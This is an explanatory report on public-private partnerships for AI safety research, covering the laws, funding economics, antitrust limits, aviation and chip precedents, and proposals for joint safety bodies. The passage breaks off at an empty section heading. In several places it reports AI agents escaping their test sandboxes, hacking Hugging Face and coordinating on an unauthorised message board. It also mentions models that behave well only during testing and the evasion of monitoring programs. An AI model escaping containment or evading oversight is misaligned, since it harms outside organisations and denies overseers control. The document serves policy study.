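# Public-private partnerships for AI safety research, and how public pressure and accidents bring governments and companies to them

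## What governments, AI companies and the public each bring to AI safety

A public-private partnership for AI safety research is a standing arrangement in which a government and AI companies share funding, access, staff or decisions for a common task. Such partnerships are proposed because no single party has everything the work needs. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems know the most about them. Governments can make law, gather intelligence and act for people who aren't the companies' customers. The public has little say over the details, but it can put strong pressure on both governments and companies.

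### The basic terms

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, such as the models behind Anthropic's Claude. One such model can draft contracts, write software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older programs did one job each. Because the frontier moves, a model that counted two years ago may not count now. Laws need a more definite test, and legislators have mostly chosen the computing power used in training. New York's RAISE Act, as LexBlog summarises it, applies to models whose training uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which would take a machine doing a trillion operations a second about three million years. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group ARI, sets the same threshold but concedes that better algorithms may let models trained with less computing power catch up with today's best.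 It proposes that the regulator revise the number on a fixed cycle and eventually switch to a definition based on what models can do.

Frontier developers are the few companies, such as OpenAI, that build these models. Definitions of this group also vary. New York's RAISE Act places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. ARI would instead cover any company that passes the computing threshold and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A well-funded startup with few customers could meet ARI's spending test without reaching New York's revenue threshold.

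Safety research aims to measure, prevent and contain harm from AI systems, including those that act against their developers' intentions. For example, if a company wants to give an AI agent (a model that carries out computer tasks by itself) access to its accounts, a safety researcher might build a second program that watches the agent and stops it when it opens a file outside its task. The researcher might then spend weeks looking for ways to evade that program.

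An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. One set-up can test all three. Evaluators build a practice network inside a sandbox, which is a sealed-off computing environment, and ask the model to break in. They measure its capability by how often it succeeds, and its tendencies by whether it leaves alone the machines that the instructions put off limits. If the public version of the model should refuse such requests, they can also test its safeguards by counting how often clever wording gets round the refusal. The tests themselves carry some danger. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had got out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

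### Who holds what

The companies have the models, including versions that nobody outside has seen. They also have the computing power. According to ARI, only the largest training runs today reach 10²⁶ operations, which few organisations can pay for. The companies employ most of the specialists too, and ARI grants that developers have the deepest technical expertise, although it wants a strong regulator. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, starts from much the same premise. Some of its contributors' later moves reflect this, as one writer has since gone to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI, though another writer went to California's emergency services office.

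A company that has a model does not necessarily understand it, though. Nat Purser, who works on policy at an institute that promotes AI audits, said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is getting harder to tell why models do what they do. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that even the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A company therefore brings a partnership access to its models, along with the people best placed to study them, but it cannot necessarily explain what the models do.

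Governments bring legal authority that trade associations lack over members that leave. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

Governments also know things that they cannot publish. The Nvidia affair of autumn 2026 is an unusually public example. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* story that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, was a Chinese intelligence asset. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed he had been unaware of this. Whether or not that is true, a company that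 vets its own customers does not normally have access to intelligence files.

Governments also have a duty to people who are not AI companies' customers. During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and harmed it even though it had no part in the test. Virkkunen's office afterwards asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents had happened and which were in Europe. A ChatGPT subscriber could ask the same questions, but OpenAI would have no obligation to answer.

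The main thing governments lack is information about AI systems. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents. Virkkunen says that the Commission has received reports but has no overall picture, and that it learned of some cases from the press. A few governments have hired testers, at CAISI in the US Commerce Department and at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. But ARI judges that a full federal programme to examine AI systems would need dedicated money and special hiring powers, because there is no healthy market of independent verifiers to do the job instead.

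The public brings votes, purchases, labour and attention. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll for the November 2026 US midterms called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and that voters passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. Business customers can use their contracts with AI developers. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new rules, advises them to look for safety and reporting obligations in those contracts. Employees can resign or report what they see, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives them whistleblower protections, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Attention is harder to measure, but AP cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and describes a new group,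 Irreplaceable, that is spending a seven-figure sum on a campaign to halt frontier development.

Very little of this rests on direct knowledge. People can see a data centre from the road, but nobody outside the company can see a model in internal use, which probably helps explain why so many of the ballot measures were about buildings. ARI says there is already evidence that such models can reach dangerous levels of capability before customers have access to them. The exit poll also needs careful reading, because a single answer about "AI and data centres" doesn't show whether a voter fears rogue agents or is annoyed about the electricity bill.

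An episode in the first days of December 2026 involved all three parties. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed discoveries that bear on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Hashim and colleagues report that the National Security Agency, the US government's codebreaking service, urged "immediate" work on better standards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes a White House statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." Both may be right. The companies had the findings and the government had the means to judge the danger, but the public had two official statements that differed in urgency and no way to check either.

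### Four kinds of rule

Rules for AI developers differ in who sets them and who can act when a developer breaks them. They range from mere promises to legislation.

| Kind of rule | Who sets it | Who can enforce it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A company, often in talks with a government | Nobody; a breach costs reputation | The White House accord of September 2026 |
| Self-regulation | Companies, for themselves | The same companies | Safety frameworks that developers write where no law requires them |
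| Co-regulation | Public authority sets the standard; private bodies supply details or run checks | Private bodies, with the state's powers behind them | The accredited verifiers in ARI's blueprint |
| Statute | A legislature | Regulators and courts | New York's RAISE Act |

The Dumfries House Principles show how little a voluntary commitment can contain. King Charles III invited AI companies to talks in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted ten principles. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the firms that signed them in December 2026. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether the principles are binding.

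Self-regulation adds measures such as written procedures, thresholds for action and staff who check them. The people who write the rules know the systems and can change the rules quickly. ARI objects to this speed because developers can also loosen their commitments at will.

Under co-regulation, the state backs private checkers. In ARI's plan, government examiners would do all the work at first. Later, each developer would also choose an accredited private verifier to examine it, and in a final phase it would choose one verifier while the government assigned another. Government staff would do some of the examinations throughout so that they could still tell good work from bad. The European Union has a looser arrangement. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed its code of practice for general-purpose models, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* treats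 signing as a commitment to meet the duties in the AI Act.

A statute can still be mild. The RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. According to The Paypers, the maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue.

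Real laws also fit more than one of these categories. SB 53 is a statute, but the developer decides what goes into its safety framework, and the state then checks whether the developer's claims are true. Ziosi defends this as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may lock in bad rules and one that waits may leave people exposed. On this view, early laws should require the disclosure of evidence. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that tends to favour light regulation, likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. ARI replies that a published framework can still be bad, and that the state laws do not guarantee an adequate one. Much of this disagreement depends on how much governments already know. Governments that cannot yet say what adequate safety looks like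 can find out through compulsory disclosure, but once they know, requiring disclosure alone lets developers keep assessing themselves.

ARI writes that the Trump administration is regularly preventing the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. This practice does not fit anywhere on the scale. Hashim and colleagues say that a pending bill to license frontier models would in effect make the administration's present approach official. If they are right, American developers face enforcement without a published rule, and their dealings with the government are less voluntary than the documents suggest.

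### Where things stood in December 2026

The United States has no general federal statute on frontier safety. It has the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding, with deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 and, LaCasse reports, no known penalty for missing them. Three serious bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but AP finds no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. To enact a law, the Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November, will need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote to override him, and they hold 56 of the Senate's 100 seats. The binding duties come from the states. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois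 will also require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal reporting. In Europe, the Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, but the Commission confirms only the requests. Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers models still in testing, but Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that it does once such a model gets out and affects the European market.

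### From accident to agreement

A familiar account of how governments and companies come to act together on safety has three links.

1. A visible accident raises public pressure.
2. The pressure brings governments and companies to negotiate.
3. The negotiation produces a joint body or a law.

Accidents can plausibly create public pressure that brings governments and companies into partnerships, but any link in that chain can fail. An accident creates no pressure if nobody hears of it, and the Commission learned of some cases from newspapers despite its legal right to incident reports. Pressure can also come from events other than accidents. AP reports that the sense of urgency in Congress grew in early December after the hearings on Nvidia, which were about a suspected spy and chip exports.

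Pressure does not force anyone to negotiate, either. A government may side with the industry, as Trump largely has even though most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. A company may expect the anger to pass. If talks do happen, they can end in a promise with no penalty for breaking it, or in a law that takes effect late. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three federal bills, would take effect only after 18 months.

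Crediting an accident with an outcome is also difficult, because it requires showing that the accident increased pressure and that the outcome differs from what the parties were already preparing. In the United States, three measures were signed, drafted or introduced before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. The text of SB 53 in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) dates from September 2025. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and Crowell & Moring record that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, introduced a federal bill on frontier safety in June 2026.

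## Public-private partnerships for safety research: how they work and which exist

A statute such as California's SB 53 tells developers what they must disclose. A partnership gives a government and companies a task to carry out together, and four questions describe how it works:

1. Who pays?
2. Who gets access to the models, data and staff?
3. Who decides what to study and what to do about the findings?
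4. Who owns the results and may publish them?

Generous terms in one part of a partnership can hide restrictive terms in another. A company might lend a model free of charge and let government scientists choose the tests, yet keep a veto over the published report. Outsiders would then learn only what the company was willing to disclose.

In a partnership, the government and the companies both contribute something and both have a say in decisions, which sets it apart from similar arrangements. In procurement, a government pays for something it has specified, and the supplier's job ends on delivery. A ministry that buys chatbot subscriptions for its staff learns little about how the model behaves under attack. In a trade association, the companies pay and decide, and officials attend as guests, if at all. Under regulation, the government decides and companies must cooperate.

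### Why no company pays alone

Suppose four AI companies want a reliable way to detect models that behave well only during testing. The research would cost 10 units. The result would be worth 4 to each company, because its products would cause fewer expensive accidents, and 20 to everyone else. The total benefit would be 36, for a net gain of 26. But a company that funded the research alone would spend 10 to gain 4, so none of them will fund it alone.

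If the four companies split the bill, each pays 2.5 and comes out 1.5 ahead. But three companies could also fund the research by themselves, paying about 3.3 each and still gaining about 0.7, while the fourth would gain the full 4 without paying. Each company therefore does best by staying out while the others go ahead, which economists call free-riding. If two companies try to free-ride, the research doesn't happen, because the other two would have to pay 5 each for something worth 4 to each of them.

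At this price, a binding agreement among the companies would be enough, and public money would only save them an expense. If the research instead cost 20, the four companies would refuse to fund it even if they trusted each other completely, because together they value the result at only 16, although the total benefit is still 36. Someone would have to pay on behalf of everyone else who benefits. Much safety research is probably like this, since many of the people a failure would harm are not customers of the company responsible. A government could pay for all of it, but it does not have the models.

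Secrecy makes the joint solution harder. Suppose the project costs 10 again, but each company would have to show its rivals how its unreleased models work and counts that as a loss of 2. The result is then worth only 2 to each company and 8 to all four, so the project fails even without free-riders. If the government contributed 4, the companies would split the remaining 6 and each gain 0.5. A neutral team that sees all the models and tells the companies only the result might make the project worthwhile at a lower cost.

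Even with government money, legal risk can make a partnership a loss for the companies. If each company's lawyers put the expected cost of a competition lawsuit at 1, the surplus of 0.5 becomes a loss of 0.5. The government could then put in more money, or remove the legal risk at very little cost.

### Competition law as an obstacle

The main American law here is the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts apply it to agreements between rivals in two main ways. They usually condemn some agreements outright, whatever the motive, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms.

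Felstead thinks most joint safety work, such as attacking each other's models to find weaknesses or exchanging incident reports, would probably survive that weighing. But he worries that companies may not try it, because an investigation is expensive even for a company that wins, and the federal government, states and private parties can all sue.

Antitrust law has not stopped all safety cooperation between AI companies, though. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, although Felstead points out that the models had already been released publicly. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

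Under competition law, agreements to slow down are much riskier than agreements to share test results. Felstead analyzes a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which developers would stop work when any of them finds a dangerous capability. A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement, so it faces little legal risk. If several companies sign a contract to pause together, a court may well treat it as a plain restriction of output. Having a common auditor tell everyone when to stop would help their case somewhat, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. If a law requires the pause, companies do not violate competition law by obeying it. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an autumn 2026 analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, also concludes that existing exemptions only partly protect such agreements.

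Proposals to reduce the legal risk take three forms. One would extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. Under the act, courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the authorities are liable only for actual losses, rather than the triple damages antitrust plaintiffs can normally claim. The act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing of products, so Felstead suggests a narrow amendment to cover temporary pauses tied to a specific danger.

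Another approach copies a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats. A draft from the Law Reform Institute would let them do the same for risks from frontier models, and Felstead favours it. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a similar bill that covers loss of control over AI systems and cyber or biological threats.

The quickest remedy is guidance from the two federal antitrust enforcers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In December 2024 they withdrew the joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in 2000. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentary from 2026, reports that the agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February and had issued nothing after the comment period closed in May. The old guidelines would not have helped frontier developers much. They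 presumed that a research collaboration was lawful if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it, and a project that included all the leading AI companies would leave too few developers outside it to meet that test. A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask how the department would respond.

Enforcers and smaller rivals are wary of anything broader. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption, because together these could shut out challengers. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made much the same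 complaint. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concrete concern.

Ferguson's objection is strong against an exemption that covers release dates or the pace of development, because outsiders could mistake a cartel for a safety agreement, but weak against one for sharing techniques that break a model's safeguards. Antitrust enforcers said in 2014 that exchanging technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems, and Mondaq treats that statement as a useful model for AI. The legal obstacle to safety research itself therefore seems to be mostly uncertainty, much of which a few pages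 of guidance could remove.

### SEMATECH: rivals share the cost of research

The American chip industry tried a research partnership four decades ago. Japanese chipmakers gained market share rapidly in the early 1980s, and in 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the American industry's decline could become a national security problem. Fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, then founded a research consortium called SEMATECH, short for semiconductor manufacturing technology.

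Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, describe the terms of Sematech, a US semiconductor research consortium. The Defense Department paid just under half of its annual budget of about $200 million, and the members paid the rest. Each member owed 1% of its semiconductor sales, but at least $1 million and at most $15 million. These limits favoured large companies, since a company with $50 million in sales paid 2% and one with $3 billion paid 0.5%. Executives at small firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year.

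SEMATECH relied on borrowed staff, so a company that joined would lose engineers for a time. About 220 of its 400 technical employees came from member companies and worked at its site in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months. Several members' executives told government auditors that the technology spread most easily when people met in person. Foreign-owned companies could not join, even if they made chips in the United States.

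SEMATECH's members steered its research, and the large ones reputedly had more influence. In its early years, SEMATECH bought equipment and experimented with it in its own plant. Around 1990 it began giving much more of its money to American manufacturers of chipmaking equipment. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that this was not what they had joined for.

Under SEMATECH's original rules, only paying members could license its knowledge for the first two years, and equipment makers had to wait a year before selling non-members any machines they had developed with its help. Non-members and the equipment makers objected, and SEMATECH dropped both rules, but members kept an option to get new machines six to nine months early.

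Irwin and Klenow set out two hypotheses about how the members used the money. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members bind themselves to pay for research that also benefits outsiders and that each would otherwise neglect, so their total research spending should rise. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, the fourteen members stop duplicating each other's research, so their spending should fall. Irwin and Klenow argue that only commitment justifies a subsidy, because companies already have good reason to share costs.

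One study compared research spending as a share of sales at 71 American semiconductor firms, including six of SEMATECH's fourteen members, between 1970 and 1993. It controlled for lasting differences between firms, industry-wide swings, each firm's age and its research spending the year before. Membership was associated with a drop in research spending of about 1.4% of sales. In 1991 that was about $300 million, or 9% of the industry's research spending. The drop fits the hypothesis that members spent less because they shared research instead of duplicating it.

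Their model gives a feel for the size of the effect. It treats a member's useful research as

*own research + 2θ × all members' dues*

where the 2 reflects the government's matching dollar and θ is the amount of a member's own research that one dollar spent in Austin can replace. With fourteen equal members paying 1% of sales, each can cut its own research by 28θ percent of sales. Its total spending, including dues, falls by 28θ − 1. A fall of 1.4 makes θ about 0.09. Each dollar spent in Austin therefore replaced about nine cents of research at each member, or $1.20 across all fourteen. Members had paid only 50 cents of that dollar, so the bargain was excellent for them and fairly modest for the country as a whole.

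These figures are shaky. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. Two sets of columns had swapped labels. One estimate of the effect, a drop of about one percentage point, almost vanished when they recalculated it, although a version that gave larger firms more weight held up. Twelve of the 71 firms did not make semiconductor devices. When Flamm and Wang kept only makers of integrated circuits, the weighted estimates still showed a significant drop, but their more cautious methods gave margins of error too wide to support a conclusion. SEMATECH probably led its members to spend less on research, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

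Flamm and Wang also dispute the interpretation, arguing that lower spending does not prove that outsiders gained nothing, since large savings from shared work could hide some additional research with wider benefits. They cite another study, by John Horrigan, which found some evidence that SEMATECH's technical announcements helped non-members too.

Government funding for SEMATECH ended in 1996, and its member companies went on to pay more than they had before. They evidently thought the work was worth the money, and by then they did not need the government to pay half. It is less clear whether SEMATECH revived the American chip industry. Irwin and Klenow point out that the dollar fell around the same time, that a trade agreement limited Japanese competition, and that the market moved from memory chips towards microprocessors.

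SEMATECH is only partly encouraging for AI safety. It suggests that fierce rivals will pool research that each would have paid for anyway. But safety research that mainly benefits others needs the kind of commitment that Irwin and Klenow looked for in SEMATECH and did not find.

### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Airlines offer a closer comparison because their partnership is about safety. Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. In response, a White House commission under Vice President Al Gore set a goal in February 1997 of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years, and urged government and industry to pursue it together. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) began work that year. Robert Matthews, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) analyst who took part in CAST for more than a decade, tells its history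 in AeroSafety World (2007).

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) brought together aircraft makers, airlines, unions of pilots and air traffic controllers, the FAA, NASA and the Defense Department. It had one chair from industry and one from government, and each organisation sent someone senior enough to commit it to specific actions. Participation was voluntary, but once the group agreed on a measure, every member had to support it. Whoever shared sensitive data with CAST kept control of it, and nobody else could pass it on without their consent.

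The first team studied past accidents in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. It wrote out the chain of events in ten well-documented cases, marked every mistake or omission, and proposed 106 remedies. A separate team then assessed whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable, practical in daily operations, achievable on schedule, free of lengthy rule-making and acceptable to the public. A study of accidents during approach and landing produced another 192 remedies. CAST chose 13 projects from the combined 298.

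A permanent measurement team helped CAST choose projects. The team scored the severity of each past accident and estimated how much of that risk each project would have removed. This let CAST compare each project's benefit with its cost, and it turned down proposals that would have been very expensive for little additional safety.

CAST later moved from studying crashes to looking for problems before anyone died. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives an example involving the system that warns airline pilots when they are too close to the ground. Voluntary reports and shared flight data showed that the system sometimes gave false alarms and that pilots were learning to ignore it. Analysts worked out what set off the false alarms, CAST adopted two measures to reduce them, and fewer were reported.

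Matthews reports that CAST had reduced the risk of fatal accidents by 73% by the end of the government's 2007 fiscal year, a little short of its target. He puts the cost at $540 million over 13 years and the savings from fewer accidents at more than $670 million a year. However, the 73% is an estimate, from CAST's own model, of the share of the risk in past accidents that the projects should have removed. The people who designed the projects also made the estimate.

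The FAA gives a more favorable figure: the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities along with CAST. The *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, attributes the same 83% to CAST's measures alone. According to the GAO, the audit office of Congress, the FAA's official goal was instead to cut the number of fatal accidents per million flight hours, a measure that counts a crash with ten deaths the same as one with two hundred.

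Flying in the United States became much safer, but CAST's share of the credit is uncertain. No comparable group of airlines stayed outside the programme, and newer aircraft would have arrived anyway. CAST also set its goal after a few unusually bad years, when some improvement was likely. Still, in the case of the false alarms, we can trace how the evidence led to a remedy and what the remedy achieved, which we can't do with SEMATECH's spending figures. CAST later set a goal of a further cut of at least 50% between 2010 and 2025, and has since become part of a wider US Aviation Safety Team.

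CAST had advantages that a voluntary group of AI companies would lack. FAA inspectors check whether airlines have considered the risks that CAST identifies, and they can increase their surveillance of an airline that hasn't. An airline also suffers when a competitor crashes, because passengers lose confidence in flying. American nuclear operators, who share a reputation in the same way, set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. CAST could also start from public crash reports by official investigators, whereas most of the evidence when an AI agent goes wrong is in the developer's logs.

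### What exists for AI

In the United States, the main arrangement is a set of testing agreements between developers and CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. CAISI has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, its parent agency, NIST, announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

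Companies give government testers access to their models, frequently with safeguards reduced or removed, because a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have carried out a dangerous request. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The companies decide what to do about the findings, since NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements". The announcement does not specify who may publish the results, and classified testing will probably keep some of them from the public.

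CAISI's main weakness is its size. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold, in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power that the companies have for rigorous testing. She thought the new agreements might help by giving it more resources. The agreements also don't let CAISI force a developer to lend a model or fix a fault. The White House may have more leverage. It was considering a formal review of new models when the agreements came out, and an executive order followed in June 2026. CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, now has a reporting line to the White House.

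The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests models by agreement with their developers, and it has more public money than most such bodies. The British government gave the taskforce that became the institute an initial £100 million in 2023. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes one agreement, under which the institute and Microsoft will develop ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities and to test the safeguards against them. They will also study how chatbots respond to people in sensitive situations, a topic further from national security than anything in CAISI's announcement. Like CAISI under its agreements, the institute depends on the companies' consent, as it has no legal power to demand a model from an American developer.

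UK AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers working to make AI systems do what their designers intend. It started in July 2025 with about £15 million from funders including the British and Canadian governments, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. Of the existing AI arrangements, it is closest to the project that costs 20 in the example above, because public money helps pay for knowledge that benefits people outside the companies. But a grant does not by itself give a university researcher access to an unreleased model, so the fund suits theory and work on public models better than studies of frontier models.

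The Frontier Model Forum is closer to a trade association than a public-private partnership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Felstead's 2025 list of members also includes Amazon and Meta. The companies pay for it and run it, and no government has a vote. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information with one another, but Felstead notes that very few details of how this works are public. The Forum can't bind a company that wants to leave, and xAI was not on Felstead's list.

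The Forum's AI Safety Fund supports independent researchers, mainly to develop new evaluations and ways of attacking models to find their weaknesses. It began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from the Forum's four founders and several philanthropists. A separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, administered the grants at first, and the founders promised an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience. An outside administrator gave some protection against a sponsor steering money away from awkward questions, but the institute closed in 2025 and the Forum took over managing the fund. The fund is also small. If AI companies contributed 1% of their sales, as SEMATECH's rule required, two companies with $500 million each in annual revenue, New York's threshold for a large developer, would together owe $10 million every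 year.

Outsiders could not have identified the models behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face without OpenAI's cooperation. Holland & Knight report that about 1,200 agents escaped from their test environment and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that roughly 95% of them ran an internal OpenAI research model and the rest GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face could study the attack on its own servers, but OpenAI held the evidence of which model each agent was running. That August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a one-off independent investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning. Neither the testing agreements nor the Forum gives outside investigators a right to see such records after future incidents.

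## Proposals for a joint safety body for advanced AI

A joint safety body could give outsiders a standing right to see records like those from the Hugging Face break-in. Proposals for such a body differ mainly in the job they would give it. It could do safety research, build the most advanced models itself, license private firms to check developers, test models before release, or place its own staff inside the companies. Some proposals would let a public authority stop a model, while others would leave that decision to the company and only publish the findings.

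### A state laboratory for safety research

Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, proposed that the US government compel the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture under officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. The venture would start by sorting AI research into three levels of risk, much as biologists do with their laboratories. Low-risk work, including nearly all commercial products, would carry on as before. A company building something a little more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would have to disclose its plans in confidence, accept tests and audits, and keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. The largest training runs would be legal only in government data centres with no connection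 to outside networks.

Hammond also wanted the government to train models that no company would yet pay for, including some that researchers would deliberately teach to misbehave. Officials would learn what such models can do years before they became cheap enough to sell. Academics would also get access to the insides of large models, which few academics had at the time. When OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much older GPT-2, it got good explanations for only about one in 300. Hammond thought several billion dollars would cover the training. The highest estimate of GPT-4's training cost was then $200 million.

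A government that builds models more powerful than any company's might create the danger it wants to study. Hammond accepts this risk because he would rather encounter a hostile system under controlled conditions, where researchers might catch it misbehaving. He adds that if such systems prove nearly impossible to control, the project could give solid grounds for shutting everything down. His argument depends on the containment working. The sandbox that OpenAI's agents escaped from in 2026 was also meant to isolate them, although it was a weaker barrier than a data centre with no outside connection.

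The Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, proposed a more cautious laboratory under the working name Sentinel. Its scientists would stay close enough to the frontier to understand the best models, but they would not push it forward unless safety also improved. Companies would begin by voluntarily pledging their code and model details. If enough countries joined, this could become a legal requirement, and companies would have to put powerful models through Sentinel's tests before supplying them to member governments. Some tests would stay secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Sentinel would become an international regulator within about five years.

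The institute thought no funding for Sentinel would be better than too little to make a difference. It gave DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year as a reference point. UK AISI's forerunner started with a tenth of that.

### A joint project to build the models

A laboratory on that budget could fall behind quickly. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, and that another equally large jump was possible by 2030. A training run that large would need tens of millions of advanced chips, as much electricity as a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. Only the richest companies and states could afford it. Belfield therefore proposes that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models together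 with companies, at shared sites with tight security.

The partners would start with a pilot project and use its results to decide how much more to invest. Later they would absorb the remaining frontier projects and seek agreements with rival states. Access to chips would be the main reason to join. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, whereas sensitive nuclear goods each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. A small group of allies could therefore withhold advanced chips from anyone who refused to follow the rules.

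Belfield claims that an allied project would be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than one run by a large technology company or a single state. He concedes that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms made huge training runs unnecessary.

The main drawback is that a joint body would concentrate power. OpenAI, which would have to give up its independence, argues in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that competition gives people choice and helps prevent such concentration. Belfield replies that frontier development is so expensive that it will become concentrated anyway, so several democracies should share control of it. That is a good reply to a company that wants to be the only winner, but a weaker one to people who want several competing developers under a strong regulator. Governments that own the leading model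 would also have less reason to look for its faults.

### Private assessors under public licence

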